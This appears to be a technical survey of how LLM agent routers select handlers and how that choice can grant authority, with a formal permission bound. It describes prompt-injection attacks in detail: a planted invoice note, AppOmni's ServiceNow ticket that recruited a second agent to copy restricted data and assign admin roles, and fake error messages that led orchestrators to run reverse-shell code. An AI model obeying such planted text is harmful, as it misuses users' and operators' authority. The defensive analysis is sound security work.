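# Separating Agent Selection from Authorisation in LLM Agent Systems

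## How agent systems choose a handler and where permissions come from

A large language model (LLM) agent is a program in which a language model picks the next action and ordinary software carries it out. Each action is a tool call, in which the model writes the name of a function and its arguments, and the software runs the function and adds the result to the text the model reads before it picks again. A tool may search a database, send an email, issue a refund or delete an account. Companies with several kinds of work for agents often build several agents, each with its own instructions and tools, and add a component that decides which agent handles each request.

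That component is the router, and the agent, sub-agent or fixed workflow it picks is the handler. Picking a handler means judging which one is equipped to deal with the request. Authorisation is the decision whether a given party may perform a given action on a given resource. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) also distinguishes it from authentication, which only establishes who is asking. An agent can hold a valid token and still lack the authority for a request. Selection and authorisation are separate decisions, though in some systems the choice of handler settles both.

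### A customer-service system with three handlers

Suppose a software company runs its support desk on agents. The help-article handler can only search the published help pages. The billing handler can read invoices and issue refunds through a payment provider. The administration handler can reset passwords, change the email address on an account, and add or remove users. An agent registry lists each handler's name and a description of a sentence or two.

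A customer writes in the chat window that the company charged her twice in March and asks for the second payment back. The router reads her message and the registry and picks the billing handler. The software then starts the handler by loading its instructions, adding its tool definitions and passing on the message. The model first outputs a call to look up the customer's invoices. The invoice service accepts only calls that carry a credential, meaning a key or token that it recognises, so the software attaches one. The service returns two identical charges. The model then outputs a call to the payment provider to request a refund, and the software attaches a separate credential to that call.

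Both services receive a valid credential and a well-formed request, but no information about the conversation that led to the call or why the billing handler was running.

### What each kind of router reads

The simplest router contains no model. OpenClaw's *Agent bindings* describes one in software that connects agents to chat channels such as Discord and Slack. The operator writes bindings, each of which names an agent and the facts that a message must match, which may be its channel, receiving account, conversation, server or team, or certain Discord roles. OpenClaw tries the most specific match first, so a rule for one conversation takes precedence over a rule for a whole server, which takes precedence over a rule for an account. If nothing matches and a system with several agents has no default owner, routing reports an error. The wording of the message does not affect the choice of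 agent. Our support desk could work this way by giving billing its own address, but it would mishandle every customer who wrote to the wrong one.

OpenClaw's documentation warns that bindings "do not grant access" and lists treating them as access control as a common mistake. Access here means the sender's admission to the channel, which pairing rules and allowlists determine before any binding applies. The binding still determines which agent receives the message and which workspace that agent uses.

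A classifier router reads the message before routing it. LangChain's *Router*, part of the documentation for a framework for building agents, describes a routing step, often a single model call, that labels the input and sends it to one or more specialised agents. The router typically keeps no conversation history and reads only the current query and the list of possible labels. This is a risk when the query is an email with a forwarded thread underneath, because the thread is untrusted content, meaning text that neither the user nor the operator wrote or vouched for.

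A supervisor is a model that stays in charge for the whole conversation and calls other agents. In Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product for building agents, the supervising function builds its plan from the names, descriptions, inputs and outputs of the available tools and agents. In a conversation, according to Microsoft, it also refers to the last ten turns. When an event starts the agent, such as a new row in a table of sales accounts, the function reads the event data and the operator's instructions. If a public web form fills that table, a stranger's words can help determine which agent runs.

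This form of routing quickly became common. In 2024, Microsoft's *Orchestrate copilot topics and actions with generative AI (preview)* still described a default in which the system matched the user's query against trigger phrases written by a developer, with model-based choice as an option. By 2026, Robinson and Geiszler's *A New Way of Building! Child Agents, Instructions, and Descriptions* described model-based choice as the default for new agents. The 2024 text called the description the most important factor in the selection, so whoever writes a description in the registry can influence the router's choice. Within one company the writer is a colleague, but between companies it may be anyone, because the newer agent protocols let agents advertise their own capabilities in metadata that other agents retrieve, as Shi, Du and colleagues (2025) explain in *SoK*.

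Agents can also hand work to one another without a central router. In OpenAI's agent toolkit, according to *Handoffs*, each possible recipient appears to the current agent's model as a tool, with a name like `transfer_to_refund_agent` and a description of when to use it. Calling the tool transfers the conversation to the recipient, including the entire history by default. Developers can filter that history, and can hide a handoff on runs that do not meet a condition. In Docker's version, according to Docker's *Handoff Tool*, a single handoff gives the specialist control of the rest of the session. LangChain notes that a handoff may also keep the same agent and swap its tools and prompt, but for security purposes this still creates a new handler.

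In a handoff system, the active agent chooses the handler for the next step, and by then it has read whatever its tools returned. The handlers it can choose from also tend to differ in what they can do. OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs* advises developers to split off a specialist only when the next branch needs different instructions, tools or policy. Developers who follow that advice will often separate handlers where permissions change.

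### Where a handler's permissions come from

The credentials on a handler's tool calls usually come from one of three places: an account belonging to the handler or its builder, the user who started the session, or a grant issued for a single task.

The easiest arrangement to set up is for an agent to use its maker's account. In Copilot Studio, the maker can attach a tool using their own account, and everyone who talks to the agent then acts through that account. Microsoft warns that end users might then retrieve data or perform actions that only the maker's account permits. Its authentication guidance reserves this arrangement for low-risk uses, such as getting a weather forecast or finding the support team's phone number for a postal code. Agents triggered by an event can run only on the maker's credentials. *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (Coalition for Secure AI, 2026) calls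 for agents to have distinct identities, with their own lifecycle and accountability. Distinct identities would make it clearer which agent did what, but would not by themselves reduce what an agent's account can do.

Permissions of this kind are ambient authority, meaning the program holds them for as long as it runs and can use them without naming or justifying them for each action. If the billing handler's payment key can refund any invoice in the company, the handler can refund any invoice during every chat, whoever the user is.

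When a handler uses the user's own rights, the customer signs in and the handler runs the tool call under her identity, so the invoice service shows only her invoices. The agent lacks any permission the user lacks, a limit Microsoft describes as deliberate. But this works only while a user is present, and Microsoft cautions that scheduled and background agents fail once an administrator forbids maker credentials. It can also grant far more access than the task needs. If the customer is her firm's account owner, the handler gets her right to delete users even when the conversation is about one invoice. This method doesn't work for refunds, because customers have no right to pay themselves out of the company's account.

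The remaining option is to issue permissions for the task. In a formal example from *Proof-of-Continuity* (Gallo, 2026), Bob may read and write a book. When he starts a job, he selects only the right to write it, and no later step of the job can use more than that right. Uber may already use a similar system. Oleria, a vendor, reports in *On-behalf-of identity at machine speed* that one Uber agent calls a second, which calls a gateway to the tools, and that the system exchanges the token for a narrower one at every hop.

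Knowing what to put in the grant is the hard part. For the double charge, permission to read this customer's March invoices and refund one of them looks sufficient. But if the second charge belongs to a forgotten second subscription, the handler needs a right that nobody foresaw. NIST's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), a concept paper from the US standards institute, asks the industry how to establish least privilege for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict at deployment.

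A single handler can easily mix these sources. Ours might read invoices under the customer's sign-in and issue refunds with the company's key.

### Prompt injection

Suppose the payer can attach a note to an invoice, and writes one instructing whoever is processing the account to refund the last five invoices before replying. The billing handler retrieves the note with the invoices, and the model may follow the instruction. This is prompt injection, in which an attacker places instructions in text that a model reads so that the model will follow them. It is indirect when the text arrives as data, as it does here, rather than from the user.

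In conventional software, programmers solve the corresponding database problem by sending the query and the customer's input separately, so that the database never executes the input as a command. A language model instead receives the operator's instructions, the customer's message and the invoice note as one sequence of tokens, the small units of text that it processes. Labels can mark each part, and training can make the model give more weight to the operator's part, but these measures only reduce the probability that the model obeys the note. The model also cannot ignore all instructions in data, because support work consists largely of carrying out reasonable requests in forwarded complaints.

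Shi and colleagues go further and argue that a perfect filter is impossible. Such a filter would have to decide, for any input, whether that input changes what the agent was meant to do, and Rice's theorem, a result in computability theory, implies that no algorithm can decide this in general. The argument applies to an idealised agent with unlimited memory and time, and it doesn't rule out filters that catch most attacks. Copilot Studio has classifiers of this sort, which inspect incoming data and tool outputs and block execution when they detect an attack. A more practical objection to relying on these filters is that an attacker can reword the note and try again. Software that refuses forbidden calls as they arrive doesn't have to predict what an agent will attempt, so the theorem doesn't limit it.

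### The confused deputy

The damage from the invoice note depends on a much older weakness, which *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes in a compiler. The events took place about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, which sold time on shared computers, and Hardy calls his account nearly true.

The compiler was in a system directory called SYSX. It collected statistics on how people used the programming language and wrote them to a file in that directory, so the staff gave it a "home files license", which let it write to any file in SYSX. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. The company kept its billing records in the same directory, in a file called BILL. A user who had learned that name gave it to the compiler as the debugging output file. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had the license, and the billing information was lost.

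Hardy considers the obvious repairs and finds problems with each. The compiler could refuse file names in SYSX, but some users might have a legitimate reason to write there. It could refuse BILL by name, but other files were also sensitive, and someone would have to keep updating the list indefinitely. The code had been correct when it was written, and became wrong when somebody else added the licence. Hardy attributes the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources. It had the user's authority for the debugging output and its own for the statistics, but when it asked to open a file, it could not specify which authority to use.

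The staff first added a system call that let a program choose between its two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred to use capabilities. A capability is an unforgeable reference that both identifies a file and carries the permission to write to it. The compiler would hold one for the statistics file, the user would supply another for the output, and a file name alone would no longer open anything.

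A confused deputy is a privileged program that someone induces to use its authority on behalf of a party who lacks that authority. In Gallo's definition, a user U lacks the privilege (o, r), which permits operation o on resource r, and a deputy D holds it. U sends D a request, and as a result D performs o on r. The refunds fit this definition, with the writer of the invoice note as U and the billing handler as D, except that the request arrives inside data that someone else asked for. Surapani and colleagues treat prompt injection as a variant of the confused deputy in which the agent acts on untrusted content with the human user's authority.

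The handler is a worse deputy than the compiler in that an attacker can influence more of what it does. The attacker at Tymshare could choose only a file name, because fixed code determined what the compiler did with it. The invoice note can influence which tool the model calls, with what arguments, and how many times.

### Checks outside the model

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out the principle of least privilege, which holds that every program and every user should operate with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. Whether an agent meets this standard depends on how its job is defined. A billing handler that always holds a payment key satisfies the principle if its job is billing in general, which includes refunds, but not if its job is to tell one customer when her next invoice is due.

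Complete mediation requires the system to check every access to every object for authority. Saltzer and Schroeder add that the system needs a foolproof way to identify the source of each request, and they are wary of saving time by remembering the result of an earlier check. Agent systems often rely on such a remembered result. Shi and colleagues describe the usual arrangement as a one-time check at authentication, which ties a fixed set of privileges to the agent's identity and assumes the agent will behave predictably from then on. If the model reads a hostile note halfway through the session, that assumption no longer holds, but the agent keeps its privileges.

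Security engineers split permission checks between two pieces of code. The policy decision point determines whether an action is allowed, and the policy enforcement point, which every action must pass through, applies that decision. In the support system, an enforcement point would sit between the billing handler and the payment provider and hold the payment key. When the model requests a refund, the enforcement point pauses the call and sends the decision point the signed-in user's identity, the name of the running handler, and the invoice and amount in the call. The decision point applies its rules, such as requiring that the invoice belong to the signed-in customer, and returns yes or no. If the handler also had a copy of the key, it could bypass the check, and the mediation would no longer be complete.

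The decision point contains no language model, so the wording of the invoice note cannot influence it. But its decision still depends on the facts it receives. The five refunds the note demands are all for the customer's own invoices, so a rule about ownership would allow them. For this reason, Surapani and colleagues want the decision to draw on a record of who passed authority to whom and a record of where the content behind the proposed action came from.

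## How a choice of handler becomes a grant of authority

An enforcement point checks each call against the permissions of the running handler. If planted text influenced which handler is running, it also influenced which permissions the check applies.

Write q for the user's request and c for the untrusted content that the router has read. The router R maps the two to a handler h:

h = R(q, c)

Let Table[h] be the set of permissions that the operator has assigned to handler h. A handler's effective permissions are what it may actually do on this run, once the software has applied every limit. In the simplest systems the table is the only limit, so

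Eff(q, c) = Table[R(q, c)]

The attacker cannot edit the table and has no credentials. But c appears on the right-hand side, so the effective permissions depend on text the attacker wrote.

An attacker can try many wordings, so a single run says little about the risk. What matters is the set of reachable permissions, meaning the union of the effective permissions of every handler that the attacker's text could cause the router to choose:

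Reach(q) = ⋃ Table[h], over every h that some c can induce

An LLM router may return different handlers for the same input, so a handler belongs in the union even if the router picks it only occasionally, provided the attacker can keep trying.

### Five permissions on the support desk

A simplified version of the support desk has five permissions. The help-article handler can read help articles. The billing handler can read an invoice and issue a refund. The administration handler can read any record and set a user's role.

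A customer types "summarise my last invoice", and the router picks the billing handler, which retrieves the invoice and a note the payer attached. In the note, the payer claims that the account has the wrong role and that administration must correct it before anyone can summarise the invoice. If the billing handler can hand the conversation on, its model chooses the next handler with the note in its context. If the model acts on the note, it starts the administration handler, which has permission to read any record and set roles.

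Other notes could cause the other handlers to be chosen, so the attacker can reach all five permissions through a request that needs only one. A single choice grants at most two permissions, because no handler has more. But a supervisor that calls several handlers in one conversation could use all five before the customer gets her summary.

Even without an attacker, the desk grants more authority than the task needs, because the billing handler can issue refunds when it is only summarising. If planted text can choose the handler, the excess authority can come from any row of the table instead of just one.

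### Looking up permissions after routing

An obvious repair is to stop letting the model set permissions. The model outputs only a handler's name, and separate code with no language model in it looks up that name in a table the model cannot edit, then attaches the credentials listed there. The lookup always returns the correct row for that name.

Moving the lookup changes where the software computes the effective permissions, but they are still Table[R(q, c)], and the attacker can still influence the key.

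The repair has some value because the model can no longer introduce a permission that isn't in the table, the code can reject an unknown handler name, and an auditor can calculate the worst case from the table. However, the worst case for the support desk is still five.

Restricting the router's output doesn't help either. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, discuss a workflow that asks a source whether a draft is approved for external release and accepts only "yes" or "no". The answer carries almost no information, but a "yes" can still cause confidential data to leave the company. They conclude that the system must check whether the source has the authority to make that decision, however short its answer. Similarly, a router that can output only one of three handler names can still grant authority through its choice.

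A more accurate router would make attacks rarer, but accuracy alone cannot guarantee correct authorisation. *Conflux* (Buckley and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) proves this by comparing two runs in which the model reads exactly the same text and the user makes the same request. In one run, a document in that text was written by someone who may perform the requested action. In the other, it was written by someone who may not. A deterministic defence that sees only the text and the request must make the same decision in both runs, so it either permits an unauthorised action or refuses an authorised one. To decide correctly, it needs to know who wrote the document, which the text cannot reliably show.

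This problem predates language models. *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, by Rajani, Garg and Rezk, studies it in a small programming language designed for proofs. Under the paper's basic definition, a program is free of confused deputy attacks if every protected memory location that interests the attacker meets one of two conditions. Either the attacker cannot change the value that ends up there, or the attacker could have written that value directly. Hardy's compiler meets neither condition for the billing file. Capabilities fix the compiler because an attacker who may not write to the billing file can never obtain a reference to it, and so cannot pass one to the compiler.

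They then give an attack that capabilities do not prevent. A privileged program reads a true-or-false value that the attacker can set, and writes 41 to a protected location if the value is true or 42 if it is false. The attacker passes no reference, so the capability check has nothing to block, but the attacker still determines what the program writes. A router followed by a lookup has the same structure, with the handler's name in place of the true-or-false value and the handler's credentials in place of the program's own reference.

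Rajani and colleagues can prevent this attack by tracking influence through branches as well as copied data. Anything written inside a branch then carries a label showing who could have influenced the branch. Their lower-overhead method, which tracks only copied data, gives no guarantee for this program. In an agent system, an attacker can therefore still cause a refund call whose amount and invoice number come from trusted records, if planted text caused the billing handler to run.

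### Adding limits that planted text cannot influence

To obtain a real bound, the system has to intersect the table with sets that do not depend on c:

Eff(q, c) = Table[R(q, c)] ∩ Rights(user) ∩ Grant(q)

A permission is kept only if it is in all three sets. Rights(user) is what the operator allows the system to do at this user's request. For a customer, that means reading help articles and her own invoices, and having the desk refund her own charges under the operator's rules.

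The task grant, Grant(q), is the set of actions that the user's own request justifies, fixed without reading untrusted content. *TraceGrant* (2026) uses a close equivalent, an "authorized effect boundary" derived from the trusted request. Outside data can supply values within that boundary but cannot extend it. In its example, the user authorises sending a particular report, and a restricted search of the workspace supplies the recipient. Deriving such a boundary from an English sentence is a separate, hard problem. For "summarise my last invoice", we assume that the grant contains only permission to read an invoice.

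| Handler that the attacker induces | Table alone | With a customer's rights | With the task grant as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help articles | read help articles | read help articles | none |
| Billing | read invoice, refund | read invoice, refund | read invoice |
| Administration | read any record, set role | none | none |
| Reachable permissions | 5 | 3 | 1 |

The same reasoning works for any table. Whatever handler the router returns, the effective permissions lie inside Rights(user) ∩ Grant(q), which does not depend on c. The union of the effective permissions across several handlers therefore lies inside it too. The bound holds even if the attacker can choose the handler outright, so the operator can rely on it without knowing how often the router makes mistakes.

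This works only if c stays out of both added terms. The software must take the user's identity from the sign-in, because a hostile note may lead the model to identify the user as an administrator. The software must also fix the grant before the model reads the note. If the model revises the grant partway through the task, Grant(q) becomes Grant(q, c), and the attacker can influence the permissions again.

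Agents need to use what they read, and Zhou and Zhang usefully distinguish information that settles a choice within the user's grant from instructions that would go beyond it. Suppose the user permits the agent to send a report to the partner company's contact. The agent can use a trusted directory to identify the contact as Alice, because that choice falls within the grant. If a retrieved document contains an instruction to copy in Bob, following it would be an additional disclosure, which needs approval from someone entitled to give it. Both texts are relevant to the task, so relevance cannot determine whether the agent is authorised to act on them.

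The attacker can still do some harm within the bound. If the attacker sends the customer's request to the administration handler, which now has no usable permissions, the customer gets no summary. The note can also corrupt the summary. In addition, a count of permissions does not measure how broad each one is. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt warn that permission for an action does not make its recipient, amount or other arguments safe. If "read invoice" covers every invoice on the account when the customer asked about the latest, the note can still make the handler read the rest.

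A system can also apply permissions before it chooses an agent. In *Nexus* (2026), a design for running agents across cloud services and devices, a gateway verifies the requesting agent and its group, then applies rules that match the group, the agent and the operation. Preference scores are separate from permissions, and the supported entry points come from configuration, not prompts. In such a system, text that influences the preference can only move work among agents that the caller was already allowed to reach. Those agents may have different permissions, so the choice between them can still matter.

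### A third-party attacker and a hostile user

The user's rights and the task grant protect against different attackers. In the invoice example, the user is an ordinary customer, and the attacker is a third party who plants text for the user's agent to read. If an administrator at the software company asks for the same summary, intersecting the table with her rights removes nothing, because she is allowed to do all five things. The attacker can again reach five permissions, and only the task grant reduces that number to one.

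This situation is common because staff with broad rights spend much of their day reading text from outsiders. Researchers exploited a version of it in ServiceNow's agents. Limiting an agent to its user's rights protects privileged users least, although their agents can do the most damage.

With a privileged user, the strength of the bound depends on how narrow her request is. "Summarise my last invoice" justifies one action. "Clear the open tickets" might justify refunds, role changes and access to many customers' records, and a grant wide enough for that job also lets planted text trigger a wide range of actions. Zhou and Zhang suggest that a workflow can allow some such actions in advance, for example by accepting instructions from a manager's task list within a bounded set. The operator has to choose that set without knowing what the tickets will contain.

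When the user is the attacker, the task grant adds no protection beyond the limits of her own rights, because it is based on what the request q justifies and she writes q. If a customer types "make me an administrator", a system that derives the grant from q may include permission to set a role. Her rights do not include that permission, so the intersection of the grant and her rights is empty. But she can send any request she likes, and over many attempts she can reach everything her rights allow, which on the support desk is three permissions.

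Only the user's own rights and the operator's rules limit what she can do through the system. She may be entitled to ask for refunds, for instance, but ask for one she is not owed. To block it, the operator needs rules about the refund itself, such as allowing one refund per charge and only within 60 days. These rules are unrelated to planted text, and any online shop needs them, with or without agents.

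The two kinds of attack can also combine. A customer may, in good faith, paste a stranger's email into the chat and ask the agent to deal with it. If the software treats the whole message as q, the stranger has helped write the request from which the system derives the grant. The formula therefore depends on how well the software separates q from c, and a chat window does not separate them by itself.

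### Designs that tie permissions to the choice

The most familiar coupled design gives each handler standing credentials, so choosing the billing handler makes the payment key usable, and choosing the administration handler makes the administrator's key usable. Hardy's compiler held its home files licence in the same way.

Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, audited the public code of three popular agent frameworks: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the payment company Stripe's agent toolkit. All three control which tools an agent can see, but by default none has a deterministic check that blocks a call when its arguments are unauthorised, so developers have to add one themselves. If a developer exposes a refund tool to the billing handler and relies on the defaults, starting that handler is in effect the decision to authorise refunds.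 The audit covers specific versions of the code and does not cover checks inside Stripe's remote service.

In a riskier design, the router outputs a role or a scope (a list of permitted actions) along with the handler. It returns a pair, (h, s) = R(q, c), and the software issues a credential for s. There may be no table row to limit the result, so an attacker can reach the permissions in every scope that they can induce the router to output and that the credential service will issue. Mellafe Zuvic calls such a design circular, because the injection that corrupts the model's call can also corrupt the scope that the software checks it against. He would exclude model output from the policy at every stage, including when an operator drafts the rules offline.

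Zhou and Zhang describe systems close to this design, which choose a token's scopes by how well their meaning matches the task. One of them, CAPMAS, uses tokens that later holders can narrow but never widen, a property called attenuation. Attenuation limits authority after the system issues the token, but it doesn't correct a scope that was too broad at the start. If the matching step reads only the user's request, its output could serve as a task grant, but if it also reads an email thread, an attacker who writes to that thread can influence the scope.

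Models also choose scopes poorly when no attacker is involved. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) cites ClawArena-Team, a benchmark of sub-agent management in which models tended to grant sub-agents more workspace permissions than they should have. It also cites AuthBench, in which coding agents often left out permissions they needed and included others they didn't. An attacker who wants a broad scope may therefore be reinforcing a tendency the model already has.

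A model that can create handlers as well as choose them poses a related danger. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how an agent that lacks a permission can configure and launch another agent to take the forbidden action for it. If the parent can set the new agent's permissions freely, the union of existing handlers' permissions no longer gives the worst case, because planted text can cause the parent to create a handler with permissions outside that union.

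Finally, a handler may inherit all the rights of the session that started it. It can use only the rights its tools support, so its effective permissions are Tools[h] ∩ Rights(session), where Tools[h] is the set of actions its tools can perform. If the session holds exactly the user's rights, the attacker can reach at most three permissions during a customer's session and five during an administrator's. This limits the attacker more than standing credentials do in a customer's session, but not in an administrator's.

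A handler that inherits a session's full authority can hold more than its task requires and still pass a common safety test. Surapani and colleagues describe authority in a well-formed system as shrinking or staying the same each time one party passes it to another. The handler passes this test because its authority is no greater than the session's, and the test doesn't cover what the task requires.

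### How formal definitions treat planted text

Whether an attack on the router counts as a confused deputy attack depends on whose rights the definition considers. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) uses a graph of permissions, in which an edge from one party to another means that the first may access or influence the second. A confused deputy attack occurs when the agent accesses a target at the signed-in user's request, and the graph has an edge to that target from the agent but not from the user. In the paper's example, an employee who may not open the HR database asks for everyone's salaries, and the agent, which may open it, answers her.

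This definition covers a customer who persuades the support desk to set her role, but not the administrator whose agent reads a hostile note. The administrator is allowed to set roles and the edge from her to the target exists, so a defence that checked only for this condition would miss the attack.

Siu and colleagues classify the administrator's case as indirect prompt injection. An action counts as this if the agent followed an instruction from an unauthenticated source and the action does not serve the user's objective. These conditions are much harder to check than an edge in a graph. They require one function to identify which input caused an action and another to judge whether the action serves the objective. Siu and colleagues present both functions as ideal specifications because the software would have to infer this information from the workings of a neural network.

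Their treatment is also unclear about steered choices that happen to serve the task. In one of their examples, a user asks an agent to order ingredients, and a recipe site contains an instruction to use a particular payment card. They call the resulting purchase a violation even though it serves the user's objective. But in the combined formula that follows, any action that serves the objective satisfies the condition on sources, so that condition would allow the purchase.

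The support desk could have the same problem. Suppose a note directs the summary task to the administration handler, which reads the invoice and summarises it correctly. Every action serves the request, so the formula gives little reason to object, even though a handler with power over user roles is now reading the attacker's text. The formula assesses actions one at a time, whereas reachable permissions also include what the handler could do next.

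Gallo also requires that the requester lack the privilege, but does not require the requester to be the signed-in user. If the writer of the note counts as the requester, the administrator's case fits. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026), a study of identity and authorisation in multi-agent systems, applies the term to injected content that makes an agent use its legitimate authority for an attacker's goal. It has a separate category for injected content that leads an agent to acquire or use permissions beyond its task, which better describes a steered router. *AIRGuard* (2026) defines "authority confusion" as treating attacker-influenced content as sufficient justification for an action with side effects. This definition doesn't depend on the user's rights, so it applies to both customers and administrators.

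Buckley and Schroeder de Witt deal with the question of whose rights count by including everyone. An action escalates privilege if any person or agent whose input influenced it lacks permission to perform it. Their system therefore replaces the user's rights with an intersection:

Allowed = ⋂ Rights(u), over every u who influenced the action

When the administrator's agent retrieves the invoice, the payer who wrote the note joins the set of influences. The payer may not set roles, so the system refuses any later role change, whether or not it recognises the note as an attack.

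The proof that this rule prevents escalation assumes that the system accurately records every input that influenced the model, including inputs that selected a tool or a branch. A record of only each call's arguments would therefore miss inputs that steered the router. The proof covers the rule, not any particular implementation. The available test runs on AgentDojo, a prompt injection benchmark, only read data, so they give no evidence about how well the system blocks harmful actions.

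The rule also blocks useful work, because each new author can only reduce what the agent may do. If the payer cannot issue refunds, an administrator who asks the agent to read the invoice and refund it will get a refusal, even if the note contains only "thank you". Buckley and Schroeder de Witt suggest ordering the work so that the agent acts before it reads the untrusted document, but that is impossible when the action depends on the document.

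The rule does not replace the task grant either. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt point out that a list of influences and permissions cannot distinguish between two permitted actions when the user wanted only one of them. If the note's author is a colleague who is allowed to issue refunds, the note can turn the administrator's request for a summary into a refund without breaking the rule. A task grant that permits only reading the invoice would stop the refund.

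## Attacks that steer the choice of agent

An attacker can influence a router through untrusted content that an agent reads while working, through the message a user types, or through entries in the agent registry. In researchers' tests, planted tickets, files and web pages brought in agents with permissions that the first agent lacked. Hostile user messages and misleading registry entries changed which agent or tool did the work, but did not add to the permissions available for it.

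### A support ticket that recruits a second agent

ServiceNow sells IT help desk software to large organisations, and its Now Assist features include AI agents. In November 2025, AppOmni, which sells security tools for business software, published a test in which a ticket from a low-privileged user caused one Now Assist agent to recruit another. The attacker obtained a copy of a ticket that access rules barred them from reading.

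The attack relied on agent discovery, a feature that lets an agent find another agent to help with a task it can't finish, even if nobody has put the two in the same workflow. Discovery depends on three settings, all of which were on by default. The language model must support the feature, and both models that customers could choose did. The agents must belong to the same team, and ServiceNow automatically groups agents into a team when an administrator deploys them to the same chat channel. Each agent must also be marked "discoverable", which ServiceNow does when someone publishes the agent.

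Two background components recruit agents. The AiA ReAct Engine passes information between agents and assigns tasks. When it needs an agent, the Orchestrator searches the team attached to the channel where the conversation began and picks the most suitable discoverable agent. The Orchestrator is the router, and the team's discoverable agents are its registry. According to Aaron Costello, who did the research, most users and even administrators don't know these components exist.

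Costello put two of ServiceNow's ready-made agents on a channel that only an administrator could use. The categorising agent reads and summarises incident tickets. The record-management agent can read, create and update records in any table derived from the system's task table. He then created a user who could file tickets but not read anyone else's. As that user, he filed a ticket whose description field contained instructions to copy a restricted ticket's contents into the new one, with the help of other agents if necessary.

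When the administrator had the categorising agent process the ticket, the planted instructions triggered the record-management agent, which copied the restricted text into the attacker's ticket. ServiceNow's prompt injection protection was on throughout. In other tests, Costello used more complex text to make an agent give a malicious user the administrator role and send record contents out by email.

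ServiceNow's access rules stopped the low-privileged user from opening the restricted ticket directly, as intended, but an agent runs by default with the privileges of whoever started the conversation. The Rights(user) term of the permission formula was in place, but the user who started this conversation was an administrator, so the term removed very little. The missing term was the task grant, since a request to categorise a ticket doesn't justify copying another ticket into it. The categorising agent's permissions also grew during the attack. It could read tickets, but copying text into one required the record-management agent's permission to update records. AppOmni notes that the possible damage depends on the tools held by all the agents on the team, which in effect describes reachable permissions.

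AppOmni gives no success rate, so the test shows that the attack is possible but not how reliably it works. The attacks succeeded only when the agents' tools ran without human approval. AppOmni sells a product that monitors for this kind of attack, so it has an interest in the result, but ServiceNow did not dispute the behaviour.

ServiceNow told AppOmni that the system was working as intended. It then updated its documentation to describe the risks more clearly, The Hacker News reported. AppOmni also found a separate vulnerability in Now Assist, which ServiceNow did patch, according to CyberScoop.

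ServiceNow's current documentation describes stricter controls on what agents may do. Agents still run with the invoking user's roles by default, according to *Define security controls for an AI agent*, but administrators must apply role masking to agents that run this way. As *Role masking for AI agents* explains, a masked agent has only those of the user's roles that are also on a pre-approved list. An administrator with elevated access can switch off the requirement by allowing all roles. Newly activated systems also deny agents access unless a rule explicitly permits it, but customers who upgrade an existing system have to opt in.

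Role masking limits each agent to those of the user's rights that are also on a fixed list for that agent. It would probably have blocked the attack that assigned the administrator role, because few agents need a role that can make that assignment. The copying attack is harder to block this way because the record-management agent's job is to update records. Its approved list has to include roles that allow updates, and an administrator holds those roles too. The list doesn't change with the request, so it can't serve as a task grant.

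A mask on the whole workflow could offer more protection. Chen writes in a post on ServiceNow's community site that only the roles that remain after a workflow's mask is applied carry forward to its agents and tools. If an administrator gave a ticket-summarising workflow a read-only mask, and that mask also applied to agents recruited through discovery, the copying attack would fail when the record-management agent tried to write. ServiceNow does not appear to have announced any change to the default that makes agents discoverable.

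### Files and web pages that imitate error messages

Costello's ticket openly suggested finding another agent. Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025), in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, achieved a similar effect with text that looks like a routine error. They tested AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT, three open-source frameworks for building multi-agent systems.

In their simplest attack, a user asks the system to show the contents of a file, and an orchestrator assigns the job to a file-reading agent. The file contains a fake error message saying that the system must run the file as a program to access it, followed by malicious code. The file-reading agent returns this text to the orchestrator, which treats it as a report on the state of the task and assigns a code-execution agent to run the file.

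Triedman and colleagues explain the attack by distinguishing data, the content that agents return, from metadata, such as status reports and error messages. The orchestrator uses metadata to decide what to do next. Because both arrive as text from the same agent, whoever writes the file can also forge a status report. Telling the orchestrator to ignore errors would be impractical, since these systems are useful largely because they can respond to a failed step by trying something else. Triedman and colleagues call the sub-agents confused deputies because the attacker's request reaches the orchestrator looking like a trusted agent's output.

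In most tests, the malicious code opened a reverse shell, which lets an attacker run commands on the victim's computer. To measure success safely, the researchers changed the code-execution agent to write a unique string to a file instead of running the code. They also set up a server to catch any connections that got past this change. Their attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the system reached the point of running the attacker's code. This is a stricter test than whether the orchestrator picked the wrong agent.

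In the main experiment, the user sends the system to a web page, which redirects it to download a malicious file and then open or run that file. Each figure below covers 60 attempts, ten for each combination of two user requests and three fake errors.

| Framework and orchestrator | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, Magentic-One | 58% | 88% | 88% | 33% |
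| AutoGen, Selector | 65% | 98% | 78% | 38% |
| AutoGen, Round-Robin | 73% | 100% | 73% | 60% |
| CrewAI, default | 62% | 43% | not tested | not tested |
| MetaGPT, Data Interpreter | 90% | 88% | 14% | 2% |

Triedman and colleagues report averages of 45% to 64% across models for these results, but not all of these match the individual figures. For example, they give an average of 58% for Round-Robin, although the lowest of its four rates is 60%. The individual figures also show how much the result depends on the combination of framework and model.

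Success also depended on the form of the attack. When the malicious file was already on the user's computer, the average success rate was 67% to 77% in AutoGen and 58% in CrewAI, but only 3% in MetaGPT. A single web page containing both the fake error and the code succeeded about a fifth of the time in AutoGen. A screenshot of the redirecting page, with no text for software to extract, succeeded about a third of the time.

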